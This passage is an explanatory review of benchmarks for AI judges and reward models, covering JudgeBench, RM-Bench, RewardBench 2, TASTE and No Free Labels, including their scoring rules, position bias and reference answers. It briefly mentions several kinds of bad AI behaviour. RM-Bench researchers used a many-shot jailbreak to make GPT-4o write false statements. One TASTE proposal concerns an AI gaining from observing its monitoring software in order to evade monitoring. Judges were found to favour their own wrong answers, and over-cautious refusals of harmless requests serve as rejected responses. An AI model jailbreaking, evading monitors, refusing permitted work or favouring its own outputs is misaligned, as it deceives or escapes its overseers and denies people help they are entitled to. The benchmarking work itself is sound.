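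JudgeBench proposes that a judge should apply three criteria in a fixed order. The judge should first check whether each response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and should consider style only if the responses are level on both. In the paper's example, a user asks for the capital of Spain. The wrong answer "Barcelona" should beat the reply "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt to answer the question.

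The order is strict, so a small factual error outweighs any difference in style. This rule suits JudgeBench because all of its questions have a single final answer, but it would be questionable for judging a travel blog post.

LLMBar, an earlier benchmark published by Zeng and colleagues in 2023, tests the first criterion. Its 419 pairs are labeled by which response follows the instruction. Tan and colleagues illustrate this kind of test with a request to make "A salesman is giving a presentation" gender-neutral. One response changes only "salesman" to "salesperson", and the other also turns the presentation into a slideshow. Spotting the difference takes careful reading but no expertise. JudgeBench tests the second criterion, which may require a judge to work through the problem.

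### How the researchers built the pairs

The questions come from existing test sets:

| Category | Source of the questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro: college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each | 154 |
| Reasoning | LiveBench: logic puzzles and similar problems | 98 |
| Mathematics | LiveBench: competition problems | 56 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench: programming contest problems | 42 |

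GPT-4o answered each question several times, and each test set's own checking program graded the answers. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4o had got it right at least once and wrong at least once, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. Of 1,400 exam questions, 347 met this condition, and the researchers randomly chose 11 pairs from each subject. They expected these pairs to be difficult to judge because a model that can't answer a question reliably should also struggle to tell its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

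Using a single model also removes some shortcuts. If a strong model had written the correct responses and a weak one the incorrect responses, a judge could have scored well by recognising the stronger model's writing. In JudgeBench, correct responses average 562 tokens (words or parts of words) and incorrect ones 561, so preferring longer responses helps a judge little. *CLM-as-a-Judge*, a 2026 evaluation of a judge on several benchmarks, found that always choosing the longer response scores slightly worse than guessing.

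The checking programs sometimes rejected correct answers because of their format. The exam prompt asked GPT-4o to write the letter of its chosen option five times. On a question about jaw muscles, it correctly chose option I but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked it wrong. A judge comparing that response with a correct one would have found no error except the typo. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade the responses too, and discarded any on which it disagreed with the program. This removed about 2% of responses to the exam questions.

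Both checks cover only the final answer. GPT-4o's exam prompt included an instruction to guess if it couldn't work out the answer, so some "correct" responses may have reached the right letter through bad reasoning. A judge that prefers the other response because of that bad reasoning is marked wrong, arguably unfairly.

One pair that Tan and colleagues use as an example asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry each time someone uses it. The standard formula is

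capacity = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

The question limits the power of the channel's output to 2, and the noise power is 1. The output contains both signal and noise, so the signal power can be at most 1, which gives ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. The incorrect response uses 2 as the signal power and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. Both responses use the right formula and do the arithmetic correctly. To choose between them, a judge has to notice that the limit applies to the output, not the signal.

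### What guessing would score

Each judge sees every pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or if it picks it once and calls a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties count as wrong. The score from guessing therefore depends on how a judge guesses:

| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess one response and pick it in both orders | 50% |
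| Choose at random between first, second and tie each time | 33% |
| Toss a coin each time | 25% |
| Always pick the first response, or always call a tie | 0% |

Scores below 50% are therefore common and don't mean that a judge is worse than a coin flip. Mistral-7B, a small model, picked the first response in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7%. PandaLM, a judge trained on human preferences, called a tie in 479 of 700 and scored 13%. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides a real example of the first strategy. The judge it evaluates measures the similarity of texts and almost never changes its verdict when the responses are swapped. It scored 47.5% on JudgeBench, within sampling error of 50%.

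For a judge that always picks a winner, the score is easy to convert. When its verdicts on a pair contradict each other, one of the two is right, so

score = average accuracy over both orders − ½ × share of pairs with contradictory verdicts

With a plain prompt that allowed no ties, GPT-4o scored 50.9%. Tan and colleagues describe this as no better than random guessing, but that is true only if its verdicts never depended on the order of the answers. If swapping the answers changed its verdict on 20% of pairs, its average accuracy across the two orders was about 61%.

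The same formula changes the comparison with reward models. A reward model scores responses one at a time, so it can't give contradictory verdicts. The company Skywork built a pairwise judge and a reward model on Llama-3.1-8B. The reward model scored 62.3% and the judge 53.4%. But the judge gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of pairs, so its average accuracy was 62.9%, about the same as the reward model's. Skywork's 70-billion-parameter judge scored 57.4% but had an average accuracy of 66.6%, higher than that of any of the five reward models in the study. Tan and colleagues conclude that reward models generally outperform AI judges, but at least for Skywork's judges, the scoring rule accounts for the whole difference.

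Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, found a similar effect with a judge called RewardAnything-8B. It was right on 77.1% of pairs when the correct response came first and 65.1% when it came second, and it scored 62.6% under the both-orders rule. The rule is defensible because inconsistency is a real fault in a judge, but it means that a pairwise judge's score combines accuracy and stability, while a reward model's score reflects only accuracy.

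### The original results

For most of their tests, Tan and colleagues used a more elaborate prompt to have the judge write its own answer before comparing the responses. The first version of the study appeared in October 2024, and a later one added models released in early 2025.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% |
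| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.9% |
| Five reward models | 59.4% to 64.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% |
| o1-preview | 75.4% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% |

The last three models in the table write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and all three score higher than every model that doesn't. Newer models have since scored higher than any of those listed.

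Noisy votes can't explain the low scores of the 2024 models. The researchers also tested five models on MT-Bench, LLMBar and two other older benchmarks, using the same prompt and the same both-orders rule, and the models scored lowest on JudgeBench. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the best reward model had already reached 97%.

With 350 pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about five points, so the scores don't show whether GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-405B is the better judge. JudgeBench tested whether the set was large enough by expanding the knowledge category from 154 pairs to 770. Six models kept the same ranking, although individual scores moved by up to 4.3 points.

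### Pairs written by Claude

The pairs should be especially hard for GPT-4o because they come from questions on which its own answers varied. To test this, Tan and colleagues repeated the procedure with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got 270 pairs.

| Judge | GPT-4o's pairs | Claude's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude's score fell by almost 20 points when it judged its own responses. The set built from those responses has a larger share of exam questions, but going by Claude's scores in each category, that explains less than one point of the fall. Most of the rest probably comes from how the questions were selected. A question is dropped if Claude answers it correctly every time, and the remaining questions are those it answers correctly only some of the time.

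Neither set can fairly rank these two models, since each leads on the pairs the other wrote. The researchers also infer from GPT-4o's lower score on Claude's pairs that Claude, as the stronger model, generally writes harder pairs. A 2.7-point difference between sets of this size is weak evidence for that.

Developers sometimes have a model judge its own responses and then train it on the verdicts. When those responses include both right and wrong answers to the same question, the model faces the same task Claude did here, and its score on another model's responses may greatly overstate how well it judges its own.

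### Longer reasoning and the scores of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's o3-mini offers the cleanest test of reasoning, because the same model can spend more or less effort on it.

| Reasoning effort | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 63.0% | 69.4% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 70.6% |
| Medium | 62.3% | 86.7% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 76.6% |
| High | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |

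Raising the judge's reasoning effort from low to high added 20 points on the logic puzzles and 17 on coding, but under five on the exam questions. More reasoning can help a judge solve a puzzle, but it can't supply facts the judge never learned, such as those about anatomy.

Researchers have also trained judges to reason before giving a verdict, with mixed results. *J1* (2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored 42.0% on JudgeBench, close to the 40.9% that Llama-3.1-8B scored without such training in the original study. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 60.0%.

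The judge that Wang and colleagues trained did much better. It started from Qwen3-32B, a newer model that could already reason at length. It takes one response at a time, so response order doesn't affect the score. Given a criterion such as "accuracy of information", it reasons about whether the response meets it, then answers yes or no. The response's score is the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. In September 2025 the judge reached 81.4%, just above the official leaderboard's top score of 80.9%. Part of its performance may come from choosing a suitable criterion for each category of the test. When a version that didn't reason used "accuracy of information" for every category, its result fell from 76.3% to 70.9%.

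A reward model can reach the same level without writing out any reasoning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports 83.4% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 86.2% for o3-mini at high effort. Both figures average the four category scores, which gives the 42 coding pairs as much weight as the 154 exam questions. If every pair counts equally, the reward model scores higher, with 81.7% to o3-mini's 80.9%.

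The highest of these scores belongs to a 235-billion-parameter judge that NVIDIA released in December 2025 and used to train one of its chatbots. The model's page at the hosting company FriendliAI, *Dedicated Endpoints*, lists its overall score as 87.4%. The table compares the leading judges, and the scores in its last column weight every pair equally.

| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All pairs |
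|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
| Wang and colleagues' reasoning judge | 74.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork's reward model | 79.9% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 85.7% | 81.7% |
| NVIDIA's 235B judge | 78.6% | 95.9% | 91.1% | 95.2% | 87.4% |

Skywork's reward model is the best of the four on exam questions and the worst on puzzles and coding, which fits the pattern in o3-mini's results.

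Small models have improved as well. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B reached 84.0% when it was allowed to think, about the same as GPT-5.6 without reasoning. That score probably isn't comparable with those in the table, because the number of calls to the model suggests that it saw each pair in only one order. With thinking turned off, it changed its verdict on 43.1% of pairs when the answers were swapped, which would limit it to 57% under the both-orders rule. Kev-4B, a judge built on the same base model, gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. It scored 15.7 points lower than the thinking model, but 4 points higher when it could consult a reference answer, though the 4-point difference isn't statistically significant. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by letting the judge find the answer for itself, so a judge that already has the answer may not need to reason.

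Other recent judges still do badly. *Judging the Justification* (2026) reports scores between 39% and 52% for a group of mostly small judges, including those trained for the paper, when they had to be right in both orders. *JudgePanel* (2026) found that models trained specifically as judges don't consistently beat general-purpose ones, and that most of them have a position bias. Scores also depend heavily on test conditions. RewardAnything-8B scored 62.6% when Wang and colleagues ran it, but 51.1% in *Judging the Justification*. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) uses only a subset of the pairs and limits how much the judge can write, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

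JudgeBench therefore still separates weak judges from strong ones, and judges that reason from those that don't, but it is much less useful for ranking the best judges. The scores of 80.9%, 81.4% and 81.7% are 283, 285 and 286 correct pairs, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. NVIDIA's judge is probably better than those three, but it missed only 44 pairs, 33 of which were exam questions. The strongest models of late 2026 can probably solve most of JudgeBench's problems, which date from 2024 or earlier. As scores rise, lucky guesses and mistakes in the answer keys will make up more of the remaining errors.

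Newer models may also have seen the pairs in training, because they have been public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, since October 2024. Tan and colleagues suspected that earlier exposure to test data also explained the 97% score on RewardBench. Their procedure works with any questions whose answers a program can check, so researchers could build a harder version from newer questions and a stronger model's answers.

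## Later tests of hard comparisons: RM-Bench, RewardBench 2 and TASTE

By late 2024, the best reward model was right on about 97% of the reasoning questions in *RewardBench* (2024), then the standard test for reward models. The test covers chat, reasoning and safety, and has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model passes an item by scoring the chosen response higher. Some pairs come from MT-Bench, with labels checked by hand, some come from LLMBar, and others consist of a working program and a version with a bug.

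A test on which the leading models score 97% can't do much to separate them, and the remaining differences may be misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores had become associated with worse results when developers used the reward models to train a language model. Bunched scores weaken a correlation but don't by themselves make it negative. Developers may have been tuning their reward models to features of the benchmark that don't help in training.

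In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) criticise the usual way of building such tests, in which researchers save money by having a strong model write the better response and a weak model write the worse one. A judge can then pick the better response by recognising the stronger model's writing, a shortcut that JudgeBench prevents.

### RM-Bench: small errors and attractive formatting

One of Liu and colleagues' examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about a cat that is both alive and dead until somebody looks. The correct one-sentence answer explains that it illustrates quantum superposition. The wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" but is otherwise identical. A reward model built on Llama-3-8B gave the correct answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong answer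 raised its score to 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the longer one.

The benchmark has 1,327 items of this general kind. The researchers produced the wrong responses differently in each area:

| Area | Correct response | Wrong response | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with factual errors added | 129 |
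| Mathematics | A correct answer sampled from GPT-4o | An incorrect answer sampled from GPT-4o | 529 |
| Code | A GPT-4o program that passes the tests | A GPT-4o program that fails them | 228 |
| Safety, harmless requests that sound alarming | GPT-4o's helpful answer | A refusal from GPT-4o, instructed to be over-cautious | 157 |
| Safety, harmful requests | GPT-4o's refusal | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model | 284 |

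The researchers used a many-shot jailbreak, a long prompt full of examples of the unwanted behaviour, to get GPT-4o to produce false statements for the chat items. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the altered one contained an error, and the researchers dropped the prompt if either check failed. The mathematics and code items resemble those in JudgeBench.

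The safety items, a third of the total, aren't hard pairs in the same sense. A refusal and a bomb recipe differ in every sentence, and in the last group different models wrote the two responses, a practice Liu and colleagues criticise. Good safety training could raise a reward model's overall score a lot through these items without making it any better at noticing a wrong word.

The researchers then varied the style. They started with each response in GPT-4o's usual format, with headings and bullet points, and had GPT-4o write two more versions, one with the same content in plain text and one that was a short summary. Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The correct response has the more elaborate style in three of them (easy), the styles match in three (normal), and the wrong response has the more elaborate style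 in three (hard).

In chat, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the formatted wrong ones 489. In code, the corresponding averages are 503 and 658, so style probably has much less influence there. The wrong chat answers are also about 16% longer than the correct ones in both detailed formats, a flaw that makes even the normal comparisons harder for a model that scores longer answers higher.

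On the hard comparisons, a leading reward model from Skywork was right only 46.6% of the time, and Liu and colleagues point out that random guessing would score 50%. A model that always guesses would also average 50% across the easy, normal and hard comparisons. So would a model that always picks the more elaborate style and otherwise guesses, because it would score 100% on the easy comparisons, 50% on the normal ones and 0% on the hard ones. Skywork's model averaged 70.1%, so it must have averaged about 82% on the easy and normal ones. It could often tell which response was correct, but in slightly more than half of the hard comparisons its bias toward length and formatting outweighed that.

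This fixed bias raises accuracy when the correct response is the more elaborate one and lowers it otherwise. Averaging over the nine comparisons cancels much of the effect, so the average is a poor predictor of a model's accuracy on pairs where the longer response is usually wrong.

Larger reward models weren't always more accurate. NVIDIA's Nemotron reward model, with 340 billion parameters, averaged 69.5%, slightly less than Skywork's with 8 billion. Liu and colleagues also report better results for models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses preference labels to train a language model without a separate reward model. The trained model can still serve as a reward model, scoring each response by how much training raised its probability.

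Reward models have since improved greatly on this test. In July 2025, Skywork released a second generation, including the 8-billion-parameter model that scored 83.4% on JudgeBench. That model scored above 90% on RM-Bench, up from 70% for a model of the same size less than a year earlier.

### RewardBench 2: one good response in four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to the original RewardBench. Most of its prompts are new and written by people. Earlier benchmarks often reused prompts from the tests that developers run on finished chatbots, which makes it hard to use those tests as independent evidence that a reward model works.

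RewardBench 2 has 1,865 items in six groups: factuality, focus, mathematics, precise instruction following, safety and ties. Outside the ties group, each item has one chosen response and three rejected ones, written by several language models. The reward model must score the chosen response above all three others, so the chance level is 25%.

Models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, but the questions needn't be much harder to produce a drop of that size. Suppose a reward model's scores are noisy in the way that the Bradley–Terry model assumes and all three rejected responses are equally far behind. If d is the gap, then

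P(chosen response ranks first of four) = exp(d) / (exp(d) + 3)

| Accuracy on pairs | Accuracy with one good response in four |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 95% | 86% |

A model with 90% accuracy on pairs would therefore lose 15 points from the change of format alone, and harder material would account for the remaining five or so. The calculation is rough, because one of the rejected responses is often more tempting than the others, but a score of 75%, which would be poor on pairs, is not poor on RewardBench 2.

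Skywork's second-generation model scored about 85% on RewardBench 2 in July 2025. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 94% on pairs.

The one-in-four format also suits AI judges, which can read all the responses together. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written guidance for judges, shuffled the four responses, had the judge choose the best one and averaged the results over three runs. It left out the ties group, which has only 102 items, because those items don't have one good response and three bad ones. However, that group is the part of the benchmark that deals with near ties.

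A ties item is a question with several equally good answers. If a user asks for any prime number below ten, for example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 are all correct, and 9 is wrong. A reward model might give the answers 2, 3 and 5 a score of about 3, the answer 7 a score of 5, and the answer 9 a score of 2.5. Every correct answer scores higher than the wrong one, so the model has perfect accuracy on pairs of a right and a wrong answer. But 7 scores about 2 points higher than the other correct answers, which score only about 0.5 points higher than the wrong one. A language model trained on these scores would learn to answer 7 every time, even though the other correct answers are just as good.

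A good reward model should therefore score every correct answer to such a question above every wrong one, and keep the gaps between correct answers small compared with the gap to the wrong ones. A reward model can't declare a tie, so giving the correct answers similar scores is the closest it can come. The pairs in the first RewardBench and in RM-Bench test only whether the correct answer scores higher than the wrong one.

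These near ties are unusually clear-cut, though, because everyone can agree that 3 and 7 are equally correct. A reward model that handles them well could still be given a long and a short answer to the question about gold and silver necklaces and score one much higher than the other, even though people disagree about which is better and have reasons for their choices.

Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with downstream performance, meaning how well a reward model works for picking among sampled responses or training a language model. Liu and colleagues make a similar claim for RM-Bench, based on language models they trained with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning method. Both claims cover reward models of widely differing quality. The negative correlation for the first RewardBench appeared among the top models, and the same could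 happen with the newer benchmarks as leading scores converge.

Better scores haven't always made reward models more useful. Malik and colleagues note that simpler training methods, which don't use a reward model, reportedly work better in many cases.

### TASTE: research proposals and expert opinion

Developers who want AI systems to carry out research need to know whether those systems can pick promising projects. No program can check whether a project is worth doing, so the only available standard is often the opinion of people in the field. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests AI models against that standard, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to choose the proposal that an experienced researcher preferred.

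Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. To get the questions, Baig and colleagues took 93 human-written proposals from a fellowship programme at Anthropic and had the model infer a question that could have led to each. They added some questions of their own and kept 45. Opus then wrote 80 proposals for each question, which were cut to three over several rounds of selection, with Opus doing most of the grading. One of the remaining proposals is a plan to test whether an AI system trying to evade monitoring would gain anything from observing the monitoring software, for example its response times.

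This selection probably makes the pairs harder for models. Opus had already rejected the proposals it judged weak, so the remaining differences were ones it had missed or treated as unimportant. Models with similar preferences would have the same difficulty.

Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, rated the proposals. Four of them read each group of three and scored every proposal from 1, for a typical language model's idea, to 5, for one worthy of an experienced full-time researcher. They also recorded how confident they were. Then they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To see whether the resulting preferences meant anything, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. These are the results for proposals written for the same question:

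| Preferences included | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 83% | 18 |

Chance agreement is 50%, so the unfiltered preferences of experienced researchers were nearly useless as labels. Discussion did not improve them on average. It seems to have helped only where researchers ended up very confident, and even there the rise from 59% to 68% is within sampling error. The size of the score gap made the clearest difference. Among proposals written for different questions, where there were more comparisons, requiring a gap of two points raised agreement from 64% to 79%.

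Transcripts of the discussions show several causes of disagreement. In 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about matters of fact, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. More careful reading would remove only the last kind of disagreement.

The benchmark contains only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label. One proposal appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that met these conditions, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, 18 with proposals for the same question and 74 with proposals for different questions.

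Three researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38. The other researchers' scores were a check on the labels, but a model whose judgments differed from those of the three would score badly even if many other researchers agreed with it.

### Where the 77% for humans comes from

For many pairs of proposals, nobody outside the first researcher's discussion pair had read both, so Baig and colleagues constructed a substitute for the human choice. For each proposal, they drew a score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair. They counted the proposal with the higher score as the human choice and excluded ties. This choice matched the label 77% of the time, on 85 pairs of proposals.

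The method probably understates human agreement a little, because one of the two scores may come from a strict rater and the other from a generous one. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement. But the method's estimate also depends on which pairs the limit of ten appearances removed. Removing pairs at random instead gave results between 70% and 82%. Without the four most common proposals, which leaves 52 pairs, human agreement was about 70%.

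### Model scores and sampling error

Each model read the researchers' instructions and estimated the probability that a particular researcher had preferred the first proposal. Baig and colleagues averaged the estimates over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the original question. Claude Fable 5 matched 60% of the labels, the highest score among 19 models. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Grok 4.5 58%. Among the lowest scores were 45% for Opus 4.6 and 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

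With 92 pairs, the standard error of a guesser's score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 percentage points, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. All 19 scores fall in that range. They average 52%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, almost exactly the spread that 19 guessers would produce. The luckiest of 19 guessers would be expected to score about 60%, so Fable 5's result on its own isn't good evidence that it can do the task. (The true margins are somewhat wider, because the pairs share proposals and so aren't independent.)

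Small changes to the test also change the scores a lot. When models were asked to give their own judgement instead of predicting a researcher's, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62% and Grok 4.5's fell from 58% to 50%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, also scored 62% under these instructions.

Some results suggest that Fable 5 has real ability. Its score rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% with the most, and it rose by a similar amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. On the 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, it matched 69% of the labels, more than three standard errors above chance. If that figure comes from the same runs as the 60%, Fable 5 got only about four of the other 18 pairs right.

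Baig and colleagues suggest that models do so poorly on proposals for the same question because they judge how closely each proposal answers it. Both the researchers and the models had instructions to judge a project's quality, not how closely it answered the question. Models still relied on the question in 42% of their written justifications for these pairs, against 5% for the others. Hiding the question raised their accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. As with formatting in RM-Bench, a consistent preference for the wrong feature can push a judge's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

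Label noise doesn't account for Fable 5's overall score either. The model agreed with the label on 64% of the 63 pairs where the other researchers sided with the label, and on 56% of the 16 pairs where they opposed it. A model that judged proposals as these researchers do should have done much better on the first group.

The size of the gap between models and people is less certain. The difference between 60% and 77% is about two and a half standard errors. Without the four most common proposals, Fable 5 scored 62% and the humans about 70%. With 52 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

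The shortfall is clearer for most of the other models. Claude Opus 5, the newest in the study, scored 51%, and three GPT-5.6 models released in the same month, July 2026, each scored 48%. A model that matched the labels as often as the researchers did would almost never score that low on 92 pairs. The scores don't show that the GPT-5.6 models are worse than guessing, though, because random guessing on so few pairs often scores a few points below 50%.

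The test may understate how well both the researchers and Fable 5 can judge proposals. In the forum discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. The published schedule supports the ten-minute estimate. A researcher choosing a project to spend four months on would take longer, and might choose differently.

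### Progress with and without a checkable answer

Scores have risen quickly on tests where most labels are based on something other than opinion. On JudgeBench, the best score rose from 64% for the leading 2024 judges without long reasoning to 87% at the end of 2025, and scores on RM-Bench rose similarly. TASTE shows no such rise. The five models in the original study that were released by February 2026 average 50%, and the seven from July 2026 average 52%. This comparison covers only ten months, but models improved a great deal on other tasks in that time.

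The quality gap that people see between responses doesn't explain the low scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 77% agreement between two raters implies a gap of about 1.9, and a judge that always picked the better response would match 87% of the labels. Human raters in the MT-Bench study had similar agreement, 81% without ties, and GPT-4 matched them 85% of the time in 2023. So pairs that people find about equally clear can be easy for an AI judge when they are chatbot answers and very hard when they are research proposals.

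One reason may be that models can learn to check answers by practicing on problems with answer keys, but have little comparable material for learning which research projects were good ideas. They are also trained on vast numbers of ordinary preferences about chatbot answers, which would help on MT-Bench but not here. The selection of proposals by Opus 4.6 probably contributed too.

TASTE's labels record which proposals a few researchers liked after a short read, not which projects would have turned out better. So the low scores also don't show that models are bad at picking projects that would succeed. A model that disagrees with a label may have missed something experts can see, or it may weigh novelty and practicality differently, as the researchers often did among themselves.

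## Grading problems the judge cannot solve

On hard pairs from exams, maths and coding, a judge may pick the wrong response because it doesn't know the right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this by having six models answer 200 questions and five of the six grade all the answers. A judge's agreement with human annotators was much lower on the questions it had got wrong than on those it had answered correctly.

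### BFF-Bench and the human labels

Of the 200 questions, 160 come from BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals), which experts in those fields wrote for the study. Each question took about an hour to create and has a worked solution that the experts checked at least twice. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year. The question asks what goes into the 2023 accounts. The accounting rule for cheap equipment spreads the total rent evenly, which gives $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A response that recorded only the $3,000 paid would look reasonable to anyone who didn't know the rule.

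The other 40 are the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, which come with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the references were wrong or inconsistent, and corrected them by hand. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of 0 instead of 3, and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

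The six models ranged from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o and produced 1,200 responses. Three annotators used the reference answer to mark each response correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single wrong part made the whole response incorrect. All three gave the same label 54% of the time. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases with no clear consensus. Even a textbook question could produce such a case. In the published *No Free Labels* dataset, one annotator marked GPT-4o's explanation of the difference between two kinds of pension plan correct, and the other two were not sure. The remaining labels gave 1,036 responses for a judge to grade individually and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

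### Agreement with and without a correct answer to consult

Each judge graded under three conditions: with no reference answer, with its own answer as the reference, and with the human-written one. The table shows kappa with the human labels on the pairs, from the study's 2026 revision.

| Judge | Judge answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Judge answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
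|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Assuming chance agreement of 50%, GPT-4o without a reference picked the correct response in about 89% of pairs when it had answered the question correctly, and in about 65% when it hadn't. An average over all questions hides this drop, particularly for a judge that can answer most of them.

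Two other things could contribute to the gap. Questions that GPT-4o gets wrong are probably harder for any judge to grade, because the wrong responses are more convincing. The judges were also grading some of their own responses. A preference for its own responses would lead GPT-4o to the right verdict on questions it answered correctly and the wrong verdict on those it didn't. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass a wrong response if they had written it.

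The judge's lack of a correct answer still seems to matter most. When GPT-4o is given human references, with the questions and responses unchanged, its kappa on the questions it had got wrong rises from 0.30 to 0.83. Some of that rise occurs because the annotators had the same references and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference contains a mistake, a judge and an annotator who both follow it will agree and both be wrong. Such mistakes are probably rare, but one human reference divides 183.16 million by 550.75 million and gives 33.24% instead of 33.26%.

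A judge's own answer is a much less reliable reference. Using it raised every judge's kappa on questions the judge had answered correctly, but raised none of them on the other questions. This is expected, because a judge that grades against its own wrong answer will tend to fail correct responses and pass those that make the same mistake.

With human references, a weak judge outperformed a strong judge that used its own references. On single responses, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 and GPT-4o reached 0.52, and the result held when the researchers rewrote the prompt. On pairs, however, the two had similar F1 scores (0.85 and 0.86). F1 combines how many of the correct responses a judge finds with how often it is right when it calls a response correct. GPT-4o beat Qwen when both had human references, so a good reference reduces the need for a strong judge but doesn't remove it.

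These judges all date from 2024. Today's models can probably answer most of the questions, so repeating the test with them as judges would require harder questions.

### Which references help

As references, GPT-4o answers that annotators had marked correct helped the judges about as much as the human-written solutions did. A developer can therefore have experts check model-written solutions, which should usually be quicker than writing new ones.

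Wrong references made judges fail many correct responses, and could be worse than no reference at all. References taken from unrelated questions didn't have this effect, presumably because judges can detect that they don't apply. The 15 faulty MT-Bench references are the harmful kind, because each is a plausible solution to the right question with a mistake in it.

Judges don't always follow the reference, either. In one case the researchers gave GPT-4o a reference that mixed up annuities with individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o pointed out the errors and passed the correct response. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this systematically by replacing the correct name in a reference with a wrong one and asking judges to grade by the altered version. Reliability dropped sharply across many judges because they relied on their own knowledge instead. Common changes to the prompt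 didn't fix the problem.

Ignoring a false reference can be useful because it produces a true verdict. But a judge with a confident false belief could also overrule a correct reference, on the questions where it needs one. This can't have happened often in the study by Krumdick and colleagues, since kappas with human references stayed between 0.56 and 0.92 on pairs from questions the judge had got wrong.

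References also fail when they list only some of a question's correct answers. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges working from references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several judges doesn't help, because they all make the same mistake. Without any reference, judges usually make the opposite error and give too much credit to wrong answers.

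### Misgrading problems the judge can solve

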